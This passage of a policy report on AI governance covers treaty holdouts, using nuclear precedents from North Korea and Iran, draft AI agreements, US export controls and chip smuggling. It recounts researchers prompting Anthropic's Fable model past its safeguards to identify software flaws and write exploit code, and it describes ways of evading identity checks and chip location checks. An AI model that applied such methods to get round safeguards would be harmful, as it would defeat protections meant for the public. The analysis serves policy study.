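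They also explain that governments have done so little about resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can quickly restrict a few AI companies. This makes resilience hard to rely on. Telling American institutions to choose it will not by itself protect hospitals if those institutions are too slow to pay for better hospital security.

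### Harms that defences may not absorb

With engineered pathogens, preventing the first attack matters far more than recovering from it, because deaths from an epidemic can't be reversed the way hacked computers can be restored from backups. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), also with Hendrycks as lead author, argues that an engineered pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had an effective defence. Hendrycks and colleagues later added the example of "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade immune systems altogether.

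Narayanan and Kapoor reply that getting information is only one step in a biological attack. An attacker must also obtain materials and equipment and have laboratory skill, so governments can intervene at those points whether or not AI was involved. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that the practical steps are difficult.

That reply works well against small terrorist groups but poorly against state laboratories, which already have the materials, equipment and skilled staff. Chip controls and model safeguards are also weak against state laboratories, for the same reason. Broad defences such as better masks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production would help against attacks by either, and against natural epidemics.

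### Using delay

Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation but supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a particular dangerous capability, so that defenders can use the adaptation buffer described earlier. She thinks many people who call for nonproliferation would settle for this if pressed, since the measures they have in mind would delay open releases by a year or two.

Some invented numbers illustrate what delay can achieve. Suppose that once a capability spreads, there is a 2% chance each year of a catastrophic attack, and new defences would stop a third of such attacks but take two years to build.

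| Policy | Chance of a catastrophic attack within ten years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18.3% |
| A six-month delay | 17.5% |
| New defences | 13.7% |
| Both | 12.9% |

Here the defences reduce the risk more than five times as much as the delay does. A two-year delay without new defences would lower the risk to 14.9%, so restriction competes with resilience only if it lasts for years. The case for restriction would also be stronger if attacks were most likely just after a capability spread, before the defences were finished. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects something like this in cybersecurity, with a period of instability once open models match the hacking ability of the leading closed models of mid-2026.

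Toner acknowledges that her approach might not work. She doubts that societies could adapt fast enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have a lot of experience with hostile actors using dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

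## North Korea, Iran and states that stay outside an AI agreement

Toner's argument covers only misuse. To prevent loss of control, some researchers want governments to agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely, but one country that refused could defeat the purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped.

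A state far behind in AI would matter more if the leaders halted development, because it could then catch up and pass them. Russia, for example, can now reach the leaders' old capabilities, but it stays behind while they keep advancing. During a halt, it would probably progress more slowly than it does today, since it relies on other countries' open models and published research, and the halt would cut off new supplies of both.

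A holdout is a state that stays outside or leaves an agreement that most others have joined. The best-known examples involve nuclear weapons.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The others promise never to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

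| Position | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | India, Pakistan, Israel | All three built nuclear weapons |
| Joined and left | North Korea | Tested a weapon three years after leaving |
| Joined and accused of breach | Iran | No known weapon; attacked in 2025 and 2026 |
| Joined and complied | Most members, including South Africa, which dismantled six bombs before joining | No nuclear weapons |

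Iran has been a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, so it is not strictly a holdout. The dispute is about whether it has kept its promises. Membership gave inspectors a legal right to examine Iran's nuclear material. They have no such general right in Israel, which never joined.

The penalties for staying outside an agreement can also ease over time. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, ten years after it tested five bombs. India did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up its weapons.

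### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying nuclear reactors, which it never delivered. Inspections began only in 1992. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' dust samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared sites that might contain waste from the separation.

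When the IAEA demanded access to those sites in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Inspectors had found within months that North Korea's declaration was false, but without access to the sites, nobody could work out how much plutonium was missing.

The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor before reaching the 1994 agreement described earlier, under which North Korea froze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, but they could not search the rest of the country, where North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment.

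The United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment in 2002, and fuel deliveries stopped. The promised reactors were years behind schedule by then. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. It then extracted the plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

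The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, with Chinese and Russian support, and tightened them several times up to 2017. North Korea carried out five more tests in that period. Sanctions alone did not stop its testing, although pressure combined with benefits had earlier held back its plutonium programme for eight years.

North Korean state media have argued that Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya lost power because they had given up their nuclear programmes. Gaddafi agreed to give up his in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. The argument suits a government that wants to keep its nuclear weapons, but other governments could reasonably find it persuasive too.

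### Iran

Outsiders exposed both of Iran's hidden enrichment plants before inspectors could examine them. An exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed the one near Fordow in 2009. After the first disclosure, the UN began imposing sanctions in 2006.

In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, limited enrichment to 3.67% (a bomb typically needs about 90%) and accepted more intrusive inspections. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. The estimated time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

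The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. By June 2025 it had around 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its duty to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants but also made inspection much harder. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

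In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China said this had no legal force. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran apparently remains a member.

Iran's leaders could conclude that keeping to a deal did not protect them from sanctions, and that being close to a bomb did not protect them from attack. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and nobody has attacked it. But the comparison is imperfect, because North Korea could already have devastated Seoul with artillery before it had any nuclear weapons, and Iran's enemies gave its enrichment as one reason for attacking. Most countries that never sought nuclear weapons have faced neither sanctions nor airstrikes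 over them.

The American exit from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran may be the most awkward precedent for an AI agreement. A state offered chips in return for restraint would have to trust the next American president to honour the offer.

### Denial, inducements and force in AI proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one five-hundredth the size of the frontier-scale run used in this report's calculations. Members would have to report and get approval for runs above 10^22. They would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to monitoring.

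The draft deals with states that stay out mainly by denying them chips. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them without a special reason. Other chips made at 28 nanometres or below, including ordinary phone and laptop processors, would need authorisation. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though the commentary suggests that members might ban this too. As an incentive to join, members would be allowed to own AI chips under supervision.

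If a state tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft agreement rules out annexation and regime change, and requires the attacker to state publicly what would end the attack. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

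The withdrawal clause is much stricter than the NPT's. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The draft's commentary cites North Korea's departure from the NPT as evidence that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal work. A government willing to break the agreement's central promise might also refuse to surrender its chips, so the commentary mentions stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

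Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder approach in which an international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether governments enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed the check. A country that later complied could buy chips again. Belfield models this on Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept safeguards.

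Belfield wants the controls to cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and doesn't propose military force. The agreement would need only a few active participants, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not escape the controls for long by stockpiling them.

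A third approach would build the rules into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, block forbidden work, or require a licence that expires. Expiring licences would help with what they call the "missing chips problem", where a government hides chips and says it has lost them. Other governments could stop licensing the missing chips, which would then stop working.

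| Proposal | Chips for non-members | Inspection of non-members | Inducement | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Presumption of denial | No right to inspect, but members may spy | Chips under supervision | Last resort |
| Belfield | No large quantities of the best chips | Only if they seek approval | Chips after compliance | Not proposed |
| Aarne and Petrie | Licences could be withheld | Depends on the agreement | A lasting say over the rules | Left to governments |

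Denying chips would put the most pressure on countries that now buy them freely. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object if they lose access. Russia, Iran and North Korea already face export controls, so threatening to withhold chips would put little pressure on them. Legal access to chips would have to serve as a reward for these states and outweigh whatever they feared from inspection.

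Aarne and Petrie suggest an inducement that might suit Russia better. They point out that a state that has a strong military but is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it lasts. If changing the rules built into the world's chips required that state's cryptographic signature, it would have a guarantee that did not depend on the goodwill of the leaders in AI. But this would also let Russia block changes that the others considered urgent.

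### How small a hidden project could be

A hidden project matters if it can make a dangerous system before others notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. One reason is that distributed training might allow several sites with around 5,000 chips each to carry out a large run together, and each site would be much harder to spot than a single big cluster.

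Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 H100 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Large sites need visible power lines and give off a lot of heat, while a small cluster fits in an ordinary building.

On this report's earlier estimate, a project that was willing to take a year over a 2026 frontier training run would need about 40,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After *t* years the project would therefore need about:

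**40,000 ÷ 3^t chips**

| Years after 2026 | H100s needed to finish within a year | Chance of outsiders finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | Good |
| 1 | 13,000 | Good |
| 2 | 4,400 | Uncertain |
| 3 | 1,500 | Uncertain |
| 5 | 160 | Poor |
| 7 | 18 | Very poor |

The ratings for chances of discovery extend the draft's rough judgements to the sizes in between. After about seven years, the project would need hardly more than the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. The 2026 frontier is not superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. But if it took 100 times the computing of a 2026 frontier run, the same rate of progress would reduce the number of chips needed to 40,000 in just over four years.

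This is why the draft restricts research on better algorithms as well as chips, though the research restriction is harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models. Developers had produced about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would still need a bigger cluster for testing.

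Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, each threefold fall in the number of chips needed would take 10 to 100 years instead of one. That would make hidden projects much less of a problem, but the estimate is speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion. A ban would also do least to deter a government that had ordered the work itself.

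A sanctioned state would still need people who could do the research. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, and few of them are likely to work in North Korea or Iran. That obstacle will shrink if AI systems take over much of the research, since a state could copy a capable research model far more easily than it could train or recruit experts.

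The nuclear cases offer some reassurance, because informants, satellites and dust samples each revealed something a government wanted to hide. But computing leaves no equivalent of plutonium dust, so investigators would depend more on purchase records, intercepted messages and people willing to talk. Someone who informed on a secret North Korean project would need more than a confidential way to report it, and Scher proposes paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families.

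Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. This is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members cannot refuse such a visit, though Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to approve each visit, so either could block visits to its own sites or an ally's. A state outside the agreement, such as North Korea, would have no duty to admit inspectors.

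### Whether the United States and China could enforce an agreement

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by two sufficiently worried superpowers could bring in nearly all other countries, or suppress AI development in those that refused. The argument is strongest for chips, because American allies make most of the best ones, and if Beijing enforced the controls too, it would close the supply route through China, which matters most to all three revisionist states. That route would stay open under the kind of agency Belfield thinks is more likely at first, one made up of American allies without China.

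The sanctions on North Korea show the reach and limits of such cooperation. China accounted for over 90% of North Korea's trade and voted for every round of sanctions from 2006 to 2017, including limits on coal exports and oil imports, but enforced them less strictly afterwards. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The great powers agreed that North Korea should not have nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how much pressure to apply, and other interests eventually mattered more to them.

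Russia would be the hardest holdout to coerce, because it has a veto in the Security Council and thousands of nuclear warheads. Bombing a Russian data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. Force against North Korea would also be plausible only if its AI project seemed more dangerous than its missiles.

The two superpowers would also have to trust each other to keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between preserving today's balance of power and breaking the deal in order to win a race. A simplified version treats losing and catastrophe as equally worthless, and values today's balance at 1. If *W* is the value of winning, *p* the chance that the first to break the deal wins, and *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, then breaking it pays only when:

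**p × W × (1 − c) > 1**

If the chance of winning is 75% and victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, both sides prefer the agreement once the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 11%. Aarne and Petrie give a similar figure, around 10%. A superpower that put the risk at only 5% would be tempted to break the agreement, so the superpowers need to agree about the risk before they agree about inspections.

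North Korea has almost no chance of winning such a race, so by the same calculation it has no reason to enter one. It could still stay out of an agreement because it distrusted the inspectors. American intelligence reportedly used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s for its own spying. Under the draft, chips would be gathered in declared places partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary, and a government that expects an American attack may see the declaration as a list of targets.

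So far the United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. In MIRI's staged plan, secure channels between officials come before any negotiation over limits on training. A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it commits neither government to enforcing anything on a third country.

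*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development, before they decide whether to use it. Chip tracking would help with this even if the superpowers never agreed to a halt. According to Scher and Thiergart, most of the more advanced verification methods need years of work, although inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in.

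### Unequal obligations

India's foreign policy establishment long described the NPT as "nuclear apartheid", because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to everyone else. Four of the five have cut their arsenals since the Cold War, but China has enlarged its own, and none has disarmed. In 2017 more than 120 countries responded by adopting a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

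MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect. The NPT let the nuclear powers keep their bombs, but the draft's limits on training would also bind the United States and China, which would have to stop work in which they lead the world. However, the two would start out as the only members of the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto, and they could amend it for everyone. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model for slightly more than a week on 16 H100s would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be on site.

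The draft allows the council to expand, and its commentary suggests that other powerful countries might join. A larger council would seem more legitimate but would find it harder to reach the consensus that the draft requires. Belfield accepts that critics could call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair and overbearing too. The agreement would also encourage excluded countries to smuggle chips, make their own or find algorithms that need fewer, though existing export controls already do.

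Despite resentment of the NPT, North Korea is still the only country to have left it. Most members seem to think that the treaty's protection against nuclear-armed neighbours outweighs its unfairness. Members of an AI agreement might be similarly loyal if they saw superintelligence as a danger to themselves, but if they saw it mainly as a source of wealth that two rich countries were keeping from them, they might help a holdout get around the rules.

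The draft's rules on force would make this worse. Any member could attack on what it considered credible evidence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, while smaller members would have no such protection. Evidence that seems credible can be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003, and a cluster of a few hundred chips would be far easier to suspect wrongly, or to miss, than a uranium enrichment plant.

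## What the dispute implies for export controls

The United States already denies chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea without a treaty, through export controls. These laws require sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They also cover many foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need US permission to ship a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most of the rules.

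### What American law controls

The strictest export rules on Iran, North Korea and Russia have little to do with AI. The United States has near-total embargoes on Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for food, medicine and some communications tools. American companies generally may not sell them services either, which rules out renting them chips or selling them access to a model. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sellers have needed a licence to send it any advanced chip and many simpler goods, and the US government refuses most applications.

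The newer rules mainly target China. In October 2022 the United States tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and it later extended them to countries that might pass the goods on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the rule sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes had almost no access, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power.

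The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), although many accounts call the 2025 announcement a rescission. Closed weights therefore no longer have their own control category. The rule did not cover open weights, so they never had one.

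The same November regulation restricts rented computing. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a company from a restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit measures a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s, and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 countries in the main restricted group.

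At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need about 53 years for a frontier training run and just over two years for a GPT-4-scale run, but they could run 18 copies of Kimi K3 at once. The limit therefore prevents frontier training but is much too high to prevent misuse. A customer could also rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected companies. That would be awkward for training, which needs fast links between chips, but fine for running many separate copies of a model.

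Suppliers must identify a data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to name them, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers computing that somebody else uses to train or supply models for a restricted company. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them.

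BIS may not have the power to do all this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote computing, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that in doing so BIS apparently assumed existing law was not enough. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill to become law.

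Congress may soon tighten export controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, including those from Dutch and Japanese companies. The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips had been diverted. None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

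### The Fable and Mythos case

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict AI models. The case shows how a control justified by concerns about a few states can apply to everyone.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

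At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
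- a regulation on exports that might end up with military intelligence services in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared foreign military intelligence services could use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the licence requirement covered every foreign person in every country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

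Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow flaw in its safeguards did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government was also in a dispute with the company over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and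 fully autonomous weapons. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos only. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about flaws in their safeguards.

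American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. It is unresolved whether an AI model's answer to a foreigner's prompt counts as such a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

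Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which a skilled person can sometimes do. The rules on releases to foreigners still expressly exclude finished programs, so distillation probably shouldn't count as a release either. BIS had also concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

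Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible for model weights, which are the technology itself. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected the company's foreign researchers and not its customers. He also considers whether individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That theory might justify blocking particular answers, but it would hardly justify banning a whole model. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

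Members of Congress from both parties questioned how BIS was working. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that "is-informed" letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said companies now knew that BIS could limit a model's distribution if they ignored the voluntary review process. Companies are therefore less free to decline the review than they were.

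Anthropic already did not offer Claude in Russia, Iran, North Korea or China, so the order could affect those countries' intelligence services only if they were using disguised accounts. A nationality check would block a Canadian who told the truth but not a hacker with a stolen American identity. The order did lead to a stronger filter, but Commerce might have got that by asking for it with a deadline, as it says it tried to do.

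One report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press notes that the claim came from a single source. If it was true, the government had a better reason for alarm, though cutting off that group's access would still have been a much narrower remedy.

Businesses in allied countries lost tools they had built into their work, without notice or compensation. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to Europe's dependence on GPS. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis.

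Building a rival frontier model is much harder than launching satellites, so many customers would turn to Chinese models instead. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts this, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against reading the order as a deliberate move against Europe. That may be right, but a bank that has to plan for the next shutdown faces the same risk whatever the motive.

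In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who used to run American export controls, writes that strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. He thinks loose controls fail too, because widely sold technology eventually reaches China and Russia.

### How chips and models get through

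Russia's most revealing known supply route for AI chips ran through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, according to trade records. That model holds eight AI chips, so the servers would have contained almost 9,000 if fully equipped. Russian data centres reportedly held about 10,000 AI chips in total in March 2025. Either this one company supplied most of Russia's known AI computing within five months, or the official count misses many chips.

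Most public cases involving Iran concern parts for weapons. In December 2024 American prosecutors charged two men with sending electronics through a Swiss company to an Iranian maker of drone navigation systems. They alleged that the Iranian company's equipment had guided a drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The case shows that Iran can get electronics through front companies, but it is not evidence that those companies could supply a training cluster.

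Smugglers serving China handle far larger quantities. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that reports had identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, $100 million buys 2,000 to 3,300 H100s, enough for a GPT-4-scale training run in six to ten months. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Such networks could also serve Russian buyers who paid more.

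Enforcement has been uneven. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to its main export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to. This could help catch smugglers, because they have to trust drivers, accountants and warehouse staff who could report them.

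Users can evade controls on hosted models through the false identities, relays and resellers described earlier. An identity check strict enough to close these routes would also block many honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 200 million users, 2,000 of whom work for hostile states. A check that caught half of those 2,000 and wrongly blocked 1% of everyone else would block about 2,000 honest users for each hostile one it caught. Developers can do better by watching for suspicious behaviour and checking identities only when they see it.

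American export rules do not cover Chinese open models, and they exempt software that its maker has already published widely, so American open models are mostly outside them too. While Fable was offline, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that China has export controls of its own and might restrict future models, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. For a North Korean hacking group, those restrictions would probably matter more than anything the US Bureau of Industry and Security does.

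### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of detecting smuggling. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), these methods include inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips.

A signal-based check would typically work like this:

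1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

**maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

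If a server in Helsinki got a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip would be within 400 kilometres of the server. That would exclude Moscow but not St Petersburg. More servers and faster replies would narrow the area. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and answer from another machine.

The check can't find a disconnected chip. It can only show that the chip has stopped responding, which might also mean that it broke. It also can't identify who is using a chip, so it would miss an Iranian company renting computing in an approved data centre. It wouldn't help with the hundreds of thousands of chips that have already reached China, unless their owners installed the necessary software.

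Inspections are better at detecting large diversions than small ones. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and an inspector checks 100 at random. If 1,000 were missing, the inspector would almost certainly notice. If only 40 were missing, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, the chance of noticing would be about a third. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones. An operator with enough warning might be able to borrow replacements. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the bill's wording.

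ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee approved in March 2026 would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary could waive some requirements. The industry's main association called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do it. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can report where their processors are. That makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe, although a tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

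### What each view recommends

The right export controls depend on whether revisionist states are dangerous and, if so, why. Some people may think these states add little risk, while others may see the main danger as misuse of models, theft of models, or a nuclear crisis. The table gives the likely value of each measure on each view, inferred from the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Measure | They add little risk | They mainly misuse models | They mainly steal models | Nuclear crisis is the chief danger |
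|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking large chip purchases, including smuggled ones | Worth keeping, because it helps keep them behind | Little help, since a few dozen chips run a strong model | Some help, by limiting how many copies they can run | Almost none |
| Controls on chipmaking tools | Justified, if at all, by China | Little direct help | Little direct help | Almost none |
| The 750-chip limit on rented computing | Prevents frontier training | Too high | Too high | Almost none |
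| Chip location checks | Help against large diversions | Miss small ones | Miss small ones | Almost none |
| Strong security for closed weights | Worth having against China and criminals | Prevents misuse of stolen models | Essential | Little |
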